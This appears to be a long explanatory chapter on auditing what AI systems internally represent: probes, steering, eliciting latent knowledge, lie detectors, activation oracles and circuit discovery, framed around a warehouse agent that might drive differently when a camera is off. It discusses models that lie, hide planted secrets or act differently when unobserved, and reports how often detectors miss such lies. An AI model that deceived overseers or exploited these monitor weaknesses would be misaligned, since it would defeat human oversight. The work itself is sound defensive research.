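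A targeted search finds such failures faster. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 models on chess games and had an opponent play legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. The opponent saw the probabilities the model gave to its possible replies, so the attack needs grey-box access. One model, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17 percent of games when the opponent played the moves the model rated most likely, 67 percent when the opponent played random moves, and 97 percent under the targeted attack. A model is sound if it always replies legally, and none of the 24 was sound. A single illegal reply proves that a model is unsound. The attack also avoids a weakness in Vafa and colleagues' tests, whose results depend on how probable a continuation must be to count as allowed.

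### What a behavioural failure means

None of these tests shows why a model fails. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk taxi model and found an accurate map. They could identify the taxi's intersection from the activations with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. When they altered the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn for that intersection, so it was using the map to navigate.

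The model made these errors because it lost track of the taxi's position on unusual journeys. Training rides typically began 9 moves from their destination, but the rides used to reconstruct the map began a median of 32 moves away. The signal for the taxi's position weakened far from the destination and late in a ride, and the model sometimes applied one intersection's rules at another. Strengthening that signal raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 percent and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

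The compression test had also measured the difficulty of the whole journey, which its designers did not intend. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the model's activations correctly placed the taxi at the shared intersection after both routes. When the researchers moved the destination farther away, which made the continuations longer, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the model still represented the shared position correctly in 99.8 percent of cases.

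The other two taxi models' bad behavioural scores did reflect bad maps. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 percent of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17 percent in the one trained on varied shortest routes. Changing the training method can improve the map too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports more coherent maps from the same random walks when a model also learns to predict its own next internal state.

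*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) likewise warns that a language model's internal representations may not match the results of tests based only on its predictions. For the warehouse auditor, this matters most when the matched pairs show no effect. An agent that takes the same route whether the camera is on or off may have no information about the camera, or it may register the camera's status but not use it to choose a route. The footage is currently a fair sample of the agent's driving in both cases, but in the second, a software update that changes how the agent plans routes could make the footage unrepresentative.

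## Reading knowledge from internal activations

When an agent drives the same way whether the aisle 4 camera is on or off, an auditor with white-box access can check whether the agent's activations encode the camera's status. The usual tool is a *linear probe*, a classifier with one weight for each activation. Fitting a probe takes very little compute, and most of the difficulty is in interpreting a good score.

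### Building a linear probe

Suppose the agent's network has 8 billion weights and 32 layers, with 4,096 activations per layer. The auditor then takes four steps:

1. Run 1,000 matched pairs in the simulator and label each run y = 1 if the camera is off and y = 0 if it is on. At 20 seconds per pair, this takes about five and a half hours.
2. Record the activations at one layer, say the 20th, when the agent reaches the turning into aisle 4. Call this list of 4,096 numbers h.
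3. On 700 of the pairs, fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that p = σ(w · h + b) is close to y, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).
4. Score the probe on the other 300 pairs.

Here w · h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. For example, with three activations, w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, a run with h = (1.5, 0.2, 0.4) gives σ(2) = 0.88, or an estimated 88 percent chance that the camera is off. A run with h = (0.3, 0.9, 0.4) gives 25 percent. This kind of probe is a logistic regression. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) also uses a simpler "mass-mean" probe, in which w is the average of h over one class minus its average over the other.

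The held-out pairs are essential because a probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can fit almost any labelling of 1,400 training runs perfectly, even a random one. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) overlook this when they define latent knowledge in *MechELK*. By their definition, a model that answers wrongly still has latent knowledge of the right answer if some linear function of its activations ranks that answer first. With four possible answers and thousands of activations, such a function nearly always exists, and so does one that ranks any given wrong answer first.

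Auditors should choose the layer with the same care. Moustafa and colleagues found that a deeper layer worked better for some kinds of lie and an earlier one for others. An auditor who tries all 32 layers should choose one using data kept separate from the final test, because the best of 32 scores will overstate how well that layer works.

Nearly all the computation goes into running the simulator. Applying the probe takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations, while the network needs about 16 billion for each token it reads (roughly two per weight), or two million times as many. Even a thousand passes over the training runs take only about as much arithmetic as the network uses on one or two tokens.

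### Why a probe avoids the exact check

The exact checks were hard because they covered every compatible state or every possible input. A probe tests for only one pattern in one layer, and w is a certificate that the pattern is there, because another auditor can apply the same w to fresh runs and check whether the score is similar. Finding w is also easy, because logistic regression has no false optima where the search could get stuck.

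However, the score applies only to nights like those the auditor sampled. A low score is weak evidence of ignorance, because the information may be in another layer, appear at another moment, or take a form that no linear probe can read. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model that is only a huge table of stored responses. Such a model could deceive people even though its deceptive responses share no internal sign that a probe could find.

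### From information to knowledge

A good score shows that the camera's status can be worked out from the activations, but the probe may be making part of the deduction itself. Suppose one activation is 1 when the rota lists circuit C as dead, another is 1 when the wiring table puts the aisle 4 camera on circuit C, and each is otherwise 0. A linear probe that adds the two and compares the total with 1.5 will correctly report "camera off", even if the agent has never combined the two records. In that case the agent has possible-worlds knowledge that the camera is off, but the probe made the deduction that algorithmic knowledge requires.

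Keeping the probe simple limits this. For example, a larger probe could compute whether exactly one of two activations is 1, but no linear probe can. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a further safeguard called the *control task*. The auditor tosses a coin once for each product in the warehouse, labels every run by the result for the product the agent is carrying, and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. The agent has no reason to represent the coin tosses, so a probe that predicts them on new runs must have memorised which product goes with which label. If the probe scores 0.95 on the camera and 0.93 on the coin tosses, the camera score is little evidence of what the agent represents.

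The probe might also be detecting only the indicator lamp. To check, the auditor can train it on nights when the lamp is the only clue and test it on nights when the lamp is disconnected and the rota is the only clue. If the probe still works, it is detecting something the two clues have in common, which is much closer to a representation of the camera itself.

### Changing the representation

None of these controls shows that the agent uses the information. To test that, the auditor has to change the representation and see whether the agent's behavior changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a well-known example by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. Claude Haiku 3.5 answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers suppressed an internal feature associated with Texas and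 put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Similarly, when Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi model's represented position, its turns changed.

In the warehouse, the auditor can take a run with the camera on and replace h with

h + α‖h‖ · w/‖w‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h and α sets the size of the push. The agent's inputs stay the same, but the probe now reads "camera off". If the agent changes its route, and pushes of the same size in random directions have no such effect, the route depends on something along w. If the route doesn't change, the auditor should still check the agent's speed and its answers to questions. No effect at all is weak evidence, since the direction that best predicts the camera's status need not be the one the network uses.

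A positive result also has several possible explanations. Pushing along w might make the agent represent the camera as off or the aisle as closed, or it might simply make the agent turn left. In one experiment, editing a representation of rewards changed a model's choices, but Šekrst and Geld argue that the edited state could have been a belief, a copy of the instructions or a disposition towards a particular output. The auditor can narrow down the explanations by looking at several behaviours together, since a tendency to turn left would not change the agent's answer to "Is the camera on?"

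Richens and colleagues object that intervention tests may presuppose the world model they are meant to reveal. The auditor has to predict what the agent would do if it took the camera to be off, and that prediction assumes that the agent's representation of the camera guides its driving. An agent that represents the camera accurately for some other purpose would fail the test, so negative results are hard to interpret. The objection is weaker for positive results if the auditor writes down specific predictions beforehand. In the Dallas test, the model was not guaranteed to answer "Sacramento", and a wrong account of the Texas feature would probably have predicted an answer the model didn't give.

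### The diamond in the vault

Training a probe requires correct labels, which people can't always supply. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, described such a case and called the problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. In ARC's example, a diamond sits in a vault, and an AI model predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief could keep the footage looking normal by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the cameras. The model may well represent what happens to the diamond, because that helps it predict the footage, but it outputs only the predicted footage.

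To extract the rest, the owners train a *reporter*, which reads the model's activations and answers the question "Is the diamond still there?" People label the training cases by watching the footage. Two different reporters would fit those labels. A *direct translator* reports what the model represents about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that.

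| Case | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | there | there | there |
| A thief takes it in view of the cameras | gone | gone | gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | there (wrong) | gone | there |

If the training data contain only cases that people can judge, nothing in them favours the direct translator over the human simulator. If some faked footage is mislabelled, training favours the human simulator. Held-out cases don't help, because the same people label them.

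The warehouse auditor can mostly avoid this by unplugging the camera. An auditor who instead takes the labels from the building's log may train a probe that detects what the log records, so they should include some nights when the log is known to be wrong. The problem is much harder for facts that nobody can set or check independently, such as whether a model intends to deceive.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a way to avoid relying on the labels. The owners collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there, and explain in terms of the model's weights why the model predicts that it will appear. For each new case, they test whether the same explanation applies. If a thief swaps in a perfect copy between two frames, the footage doesn't change, but the usual explanation, that the same diamond stayed in place, no longer applies. ARC acknowledges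 that it has no adequate definition of "explanation" and that there is a good chance nobody will be able to find the explanations the method needs.

### Looking for truth without labels

An earlier approach did without human labels altogether. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search* in 2022. The method puts each question to the model twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and records the activations h⁺ and h⁻. It then subtracts the average of each group, so that the probe can't simply read the last word, and fits a probe p that makes the following as small as possible:

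[p(h⁺) − (1 − p(h⁻))]² + min(p(h⁺), p(h⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term penalizes the trivial solution of giving both a probability of one half.

Truth satisfies both conditions, but so does any other property that holds for exactly one of the two answers, such as "this matches the rota" or "this is what the user believes". A human simulator would therefore satisfy them as easily as a direct translator. The method also doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true".

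To test such methods, Alex Mallen and colleagues in 2023 built "quirky" models that answer wrongly whenever a certain name appears in the prompt. Park and colleagues report that contrast-consistent search found the right answer for 77 percent of questions on a small quirky model, compared with 71 percent for an ordinary probe. But their paper credits the method to the wrong researchers, so I would not rely much on its numbers.

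Most later work has returned to labelled data and focused on lies, where researchers can at least try to establish independently what the model believes.

### Liars' Bench and its successors

Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. It supplied the new kinds of lie on which Goyal and colleagues' probes did badly. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 examples from a different dataset and tested them on four parts of the benchmark, using a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC of their logistic probe at an early layer and at a deeper one:

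| Part of Liars' Bench | The lie | Early / deeper layer | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | on instruction, the model claims something false about itself, such as being human | 0.76 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | it denies knowing the user's gender, which it learned in training | 0.40 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | it picks a wrong answer when the right one could help cause harm | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
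| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | it denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

The ceiling comes from probes trained and tested on the same part of the benchmark. They read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the activations seem to differ between lies and honest replies in every part, and a probe trained on other lies often fails to detect the difference.

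At an AUROC of 0.13, the probe ranks an honest reply as more deceptive than a lie 87 percent of the time. Reversing its output would give a good detector, but an auditor without labelled lies of that kind would have no reason to reverse it. Labelling errors may partly explain the low score, since *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found mistakes in the benchmark's labels for harm-pressure lies.

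A detector with a high overall score can still miss nearly all of the lies an auditor would most want to catch, which are those a model tells without being told to. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports detectors with an AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. The models had been told to tell most of the lies in the test. Of the lies they told without instruction, the detectors flagged 9 percent of the smaller model's 271 and 2 percent of the larger model's 122.

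Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, question whether earlier test models were lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words by reflex. They therefore built 13 *planted-secret models*, trained to have hidden knowledge or behaviour that the researchers know about, and kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the relevant belief. One model believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

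The researchers compared detection of these lies with detection of lies that models told because a prompt induced them to. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing scores 0.50. The medians were:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained lies | AUROC, prompted → trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
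| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Classifier on yes/no probabilities for 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The probe on the reply still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, but the threshold, which the researchers had set to flag 1 percent of ordinary replies, no longer worked. An auditor would need known lies from the model under audit to set a better one. Thresholds can also mislead researchers. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the calibration code behind an earlier result, and correcting it reduced the share of lies caught from at least 96 percent to 73 percent.

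An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes but may still help alongside other tools.

### Models that describe activations

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains a copy of the model under study to do this, adding the recorded activations to the copy's own at an early layer. The roughly one million training examples include yes/no classification, questions about hidden instructions, and prediction of the words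 just before or after the recorded activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one, far more than a probe needs but within reach of many auditors.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that follow secret coded instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. The oracles matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret tested. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty.

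It is hard to tell whether an oracle is reading the model's state or merely reconstructing the text the model has just read, which researchers call *text inversion*. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model given only the text did at least as well as activation-describing methods on some standard tests. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested for text inversion directly in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They gave a model maths problems, some complete and some missing a necessary fact, and found 54 text fragments that appeared in its reasoning in both conditions. Given the activations for each fragment from both conditions, the oracle classified them the same way in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified the missing fact.

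Other evidence shows that methods of this kind can recover more than the input text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave identical text to three models with different secret words and got three different descriptions, which text inversion can't explain.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the oracles' training data and supplied activations from several layers. The oracles' score on a new set of tests, adjusted so that guessing gives zero, rose from 0.24 to 0.44. Some poor results came from oracles that output "No" for almost every question. On one task, an oracle's answers were right half the time, but the probabilities behind them gave an AUROC of 0.83. Repeated sampling also helped. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 47 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 94 percent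 in cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, but these were only 19 percent of all cases. Even with extra training on particular tasks, the oracles didn't beat a simple linear probe.

An oracle's performance also depends on the model it is trained from. *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe …* found that an oracle built from a model that already has an unwanted quirk rarely detects that quirk. An auditor who receives only the finished model may have no earlier version to start from.

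### Descriptions that only have to identify

*Natural language autoencoders* need no labelled questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation vector h into a short English description z, and the other turns z back into a vector ĥ. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so a description succeeds if the second copy can rebuild h from it. The trained systems recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

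The researchers tested the descriptions by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyme, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match, converted both versions back into vectors, and shifted the model's activations in the direction of the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts. The descriptions contain many false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. Their themes are more reliable than their specifics, and claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

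Šekrst and Geld argue that the training goal itself is the problem, because a description can identify an activation without being correct about what it does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this gap in one released system, using the system's own second copy as the judge. The judge picked the true description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed only in one false claim, such as "the camera in aisle 4 is off" instead of "the camera in aisle 4 is on", the judge picked the true description 60 percent of the time, with a standard error of 7 points, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

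The compute they require also limits their use. The main stage of training for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, or 576 GPU-hours, and describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them. If several descriptions of the warehouse agent's activations mention a dark lamp, the auditor can fit a probe for the lamp in seconds, push the activations along the probe's direction, and see whether the agent still turns into aisle 4.

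## Explaining how the system reaches its answers

A probe can show that the agent's activations encode the camera's status, and changing the activations can show that the status affects the agent's route. An auditor who also wants to know how the agent works out the status has to look for a *circuit*, a small set of the network's components and the connections between them that accounts for a particular behaviour. A component can be a single unit or a group of units.

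Suppose the auditor finds four such components in the warehouse agent. One is active when the rota lists a power cut, and another when the wiring table puts the aisle 4 camera on the affected line. A third is active only when both of these are, and it drives a fourth that steers the agent around the aisle. The auditor can then report that the agent itself combines the two records. A probe is weaker evidence for this because the probe might be combining them. The auditor can also predict what the agent will do on nights nobody has simulated. For example, if the wiring table wrongly puts a camera on the affected line, the agent should go around that aisle even though the camera is running.

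### Faithful circuits and small ones

Researchers test a proposed circuit by holding every component outside it at a fixed value and checking whether the network still gives the same answers. They call this *patching*. Each fixed value may be zero or the component's average over a set of inputs. Let f(x) be the network's output on input x, and f_C(x) its output when only the components in circuit C can vary. C is *faithful* on a set of inputs, with tolerance δ, if f_C(x) and f(x) differ by at most δ for every x in the set.

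Every network is a faithful circuit for itself, so a useful circuit also has to be small. "Small" can mean several things, which Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate with a toy network. It has two yes/no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of its terms are 1. The network outputs v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ … ⊕ v₆. Equal terms cancel, leaving x₂.

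| Kind of circuit | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | there is a component whose removal breaks it | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

Let x₁ mean "the rota lists a power cut" and x₂ mean "the lamp is dark". The circuit {v₁} uses only the lamp. The circuit {v₂, v₄} uses the rota and checks whether the lamp's state matches it. Both circuits match the whole network on every input, so an auditor who found {v₁} and reported that the agent ignores the rota would be choosing one of several equally good explanations. A faithful circuit shows one way part of the network can produce the behaviour.

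### The cost of finding one

Even checking whether a circuit matches the network on every input is coNP-hard, by a reduction like the one for the camera rules. If a network computes a formula F, a circuit that always outputs 1 matches it on every input exactly when F is a tautology. To find the smallest faithful circuit, an auditor may have to repeat this check for a large share of the 2ᵐ possible subsets of the network's m components.

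Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied many versions of this search in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). These include finding the smallest part of a network that is enough to produce a behaviour, and finding the smallest part whose removal changes that behaviour, either on one input or on all inputs. They studied *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. Many of these problems are intractable, and many remain intractable even when certain features of the network or circuit are small, or when an approximate answer is enough.

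Quasi-minimal circuits are a more modest target. The auditor puts the components in some order and removes the first k of them. Removing none leaves the network faithful, and removing all of them presumably breaks it, so there is some k in between at which removing one more component breaks it. A binary search finds such a point in about ten tests for 1,000 components. Each test is a single run of the network if the auditor asks about only one input, but even one test may take too long if the circuit has to be faithful on a range of inputs.

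Going through the components one at a time, and removing each one if the circuit stays faithful without it, takes 1,000 tests. Repeating this until no single component can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but can take up to a million tests. One pass is enough to reach a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it. Faithfulness isn't monotonic in the toy network, since {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not.

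### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers usually test a circuit's faithfulness on a sample of inputs, but Hadad and colleagues prove it for every input within a small distance of given examples. They feed the network and the circuit the same input and use the verification program α,β-CROWN to prove that the outputs never differ by more than δ. A similar construction proves that the circuit stays faithful when components outside it take any values they could reach over a range of inputs, instead of only zeros or averages. Under some conditions on the two ranges, requiring both guarantees makes faithfulness monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit keeps it faithful.

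They found 100 circuits on each of four image-recognition tasks, once by sampling and once with proof. The circuits' components were single units for the handwritten-digit task and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors that the network slides across the image) for the other three.

| Task | Sampling: time, components | Sampled circuits that hold over the whole range | With proof: time, components |
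|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 0.23 s, 16.5 | 46.5% | 50 min, 19.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.31 s, 12.6 | 19.2% | 10 min, 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 0.11 s, 28.9 | 27.6% | 17 min, 29.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 0.01 s, 5.8 | 9.5% | 3 min, 6.8 |

The proved circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so most sampled circuits were missing a few components that matter on nearby inputs. Proving that a circuit stays faithful over a range of values for the components outside it took 3 to 90 minutes per circuit. Between 33 and 63 percent of the circuits found by setting those outside components to zero or to their averages passed this test.

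Hadad and colleagues also show how to prove a minimum circuit size. If faithfulness is monotonic and removing a group of components from the full network breaks faithfulness, then every faithful circuit contains at least one member of that group. Suppose that removing component a breaks faithfulness, and so does removing b and c together. Every faithful circuit then needs at least two components: a, and either b or c. A list of such groups is a certificate that another auditor can check by removing one group at a time. Finding the best bound from the groups is an NP-complete problem, but existing programs often solve it quickly.

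All of this works on small vision networks from verification competitions, but Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification programs can't handle state-of-the-art models. The guarantees also cover only inputs close to the chosen examples, so a circuit certified around photographs of a lit lamp may not describe what the network does with an unlit one.

### Explanations that yield estimates

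ARC, which posed the diamond-in-the-vault problem, has dropped two of these requirements. Its explanations need not be proofs, and people need not understand them. An explanation may be as long as the network itself, provided an algorithm can use it to estimate something about the network's behaviour, such as how often it will cause harm.

The hope that such explanations exist comes from mathematics. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal digits of π, but mathematicians believe it. If the digit 3 turned out to make up 11 percent of them, mathematicians would expect to find a reason. Timothy Gowers calls this expectation the no-coincidence principle.

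ARC turned the principle into a precise conjecture in 2023, and Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) sets it out. It concerns circuits in the older sense of networks of logic gates. A *reversible* circuit C turns 3n bits into 3n bits through gates that each lose no information. P(C) is the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time checking algorithm V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

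- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no such π makes V accept.

Property P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) raised to the power 2²ⁿ, or about e raised to the power −2ⁿ.

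For n = 10, this probability is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones, and its advice string could contain that explanation. Sampling can't replace the advice, because a typical circuit without the property has only about 2ⁿ inputs that show it lacks the property, out of 2²ⁿ candidates. For large n, a random search would almost never find one.

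The advice string resembles a certificate, but V may accept some circuits that lack the property. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37 percent, by the same kind of calculation. V must accept every circuit of this kind that has the property, and it will probably accept many that don't, because the only structure it can identify is present in both. Acceptance therefore means that C has some structure that makes P plausible.

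This tolerance for error makes the conjecture believable. If V never accepted a circuit without the property, every tautology would have a short proof, which most theorists doubt. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* argues that, under an additional assumption, the 99 percent can be raised to any level below 100. The principle also allows for ordinary luck. Jacob Hilton, who leads research at ARC, points out that someone who looks for about a thousand possible patterns, each with a 1 percent chance of occurring, should expect to find around ten, none of which needs an explanation.

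Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) show in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that some wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs, which makes these networks suitable for a version of the conjecture. If the conjecture is true, they argue, rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common and we should expect AI models to contain them. Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that the advice exists, and an auditor still has to find it.

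### Matching sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more practical standard. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes that an algorithm with the right explanation should estimate a network's average output at least as well as running the network on random inputs. This is the *matching sampling principle*. The network takes a random input x and a context c, which in the warehouse might be the night's traffic and the list of orders. For every network design there should be an estimator G such that, for every setting of the weights, some explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights gives G three properties at every precision ε:

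- G takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than the error from 1/ε² random runs.
- It is *mechanistic*.

The context is there to stop π from simply stating the answer, since G must be able to handle contexts chosen at random.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is that G never assumes that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0, and G runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. G should return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, unless π gives a reason why the other inputs should behave the same way. This would be a poor way to study dice, but it makes sense for a system that may behave well only on the inputs an auditor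 is likely to try.

A second version of the principle also requires an algorithm that finds the explanation. This "explaining" algorithm monitors the network's training and builds π alongside it, using at most a fixed multiple of the computing time that training takes. ARC believes the algorithm must monitor training because cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible inspection of the finished code reveals anything beyond what the program does.

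This creates a problem of trust for an outside auditor, because the developer usually controls the training. ARC's principle does not require G to check that π is true. ARC says that a version with checkable explanations would have to multiply the time allowed by the length of the weights, and doesn't expect this to be practical. For the warehouse agent, that factor would be in the billions. An auditor would have to either watch the training or take the developer's word for the explanation.

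### Estimating an event too rare to sample

A made-up case shows how knowing a system's structure can replace samples. Suppose the auditor finds that the agent speeds through aisle 4 with the camera off only when three internal signals are active together: one for being over ten minutes late, one for a low battery, and one for aisle 5 being blocked. In a week, the auditor makes 30,000 runs with the camera off and never sees all three at once. By the sample-size rule, the auditor can conclude only that the agent speeds on fewer than one such run in 10,000.

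The auditor can count each signal separately, though:

| Signal | Runs in which it is active | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Late | 150 | 1 in 200 |
| Low battery | 60 | 1 in 500 |
| Aisle 5 blocked | 75 | 1 in 400 |

If the signals are independent, the agent speeds with probability 1/200 × 1/500 × 1/400, or once in 40 million runs. Given the three counts, the standard error of this estimate is about 20 percent. Sampling alone would need 120 million pairs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the event at least once, which would take the simulator 77 years.

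The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that being late and having a low battery are independent. A late agent has probably been driving for longer, so its battery may be low more often. The auditor can check for this in the same data. If being late makes no difference, about 0.3 of the 150 late runs should have a low battery. If it makes a low battery 100 times as likely, about 30 of them should have one, and the true rate of speeding is one in 400,000. A fivefold increase would be easy to miss, because it would mean only 1.5 such runs on average. The estimate also assumes that the circuit is complete. If the agent sometimes speeds for a reason outside the circuit, the real rate could be as high as one in 10,000, the highest rate consistent with the runs.

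ARC has a method for networks with random weights that doesn't require running them. It starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates the distribution of the activations at each layer from the one before. For example, if a ReLU unit's weighted sum follows a standard bell curve, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, while an estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In a full network the distributions are too complicated to store, so the method keeps only their *cumulants*, which include the averages, the variances, and measures of how the units vary together and depart from a bell curve.

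*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed number of layers, the method can reach a given error faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof applies to polynomial activation functions when the required accuracy is fairly high. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

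The method was also tested on rare events, by estimating how often an output unit's value exceeds 3 in networks with four hidden layers. Using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, its typical error was below 30 percent for events as rare as one in 570,000. With the same amount of computation, sampling does worse than always guessing zero once an event is rarer than about one in 5,700.

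These networks were untrained, and the guarantees depend on that. ARC says that designing good estimators of this kind for trained networks is hard "even for tiny models". An earlier study by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton used trained networks, small language models that sometimes produce a rare word. Their white-box methods beat plain sampling, as Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* also reports, but *importance sampling* did better than extrapolating from the network's activations. Importance sampling searches for inputs that tend to cause the event, draws them more often than they naturally occur, and corrects the count for the difference.

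### Whether anyone can find the explanations

A former ARC researcher doubts that the programme can move from random networks to trained ones, mainly because finding the explanations may take far more compute than training did. Suppose the warehouse agent has learned that the lamps in aisles 4 and 7 go dark together, and separately that the cameras there fail together, but not that they share a power line. A search for the best explanation might use all its compute discovering the power line, even though it plays no part in how the agent drives, and never reach the part of the network that matters for safety.

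The same critic raises a problem with facts that have no explanation inside the network. The agent may have learned that aisle 4 is busiest on Mondays, and someone explaining its behavior can only take this as given. But if they may also take as given that the agent drives safely whenever anyone checks, their account explains nothing an auditor cares about. In 2025, ARC had no settled way to decide which facts can be taken as given.

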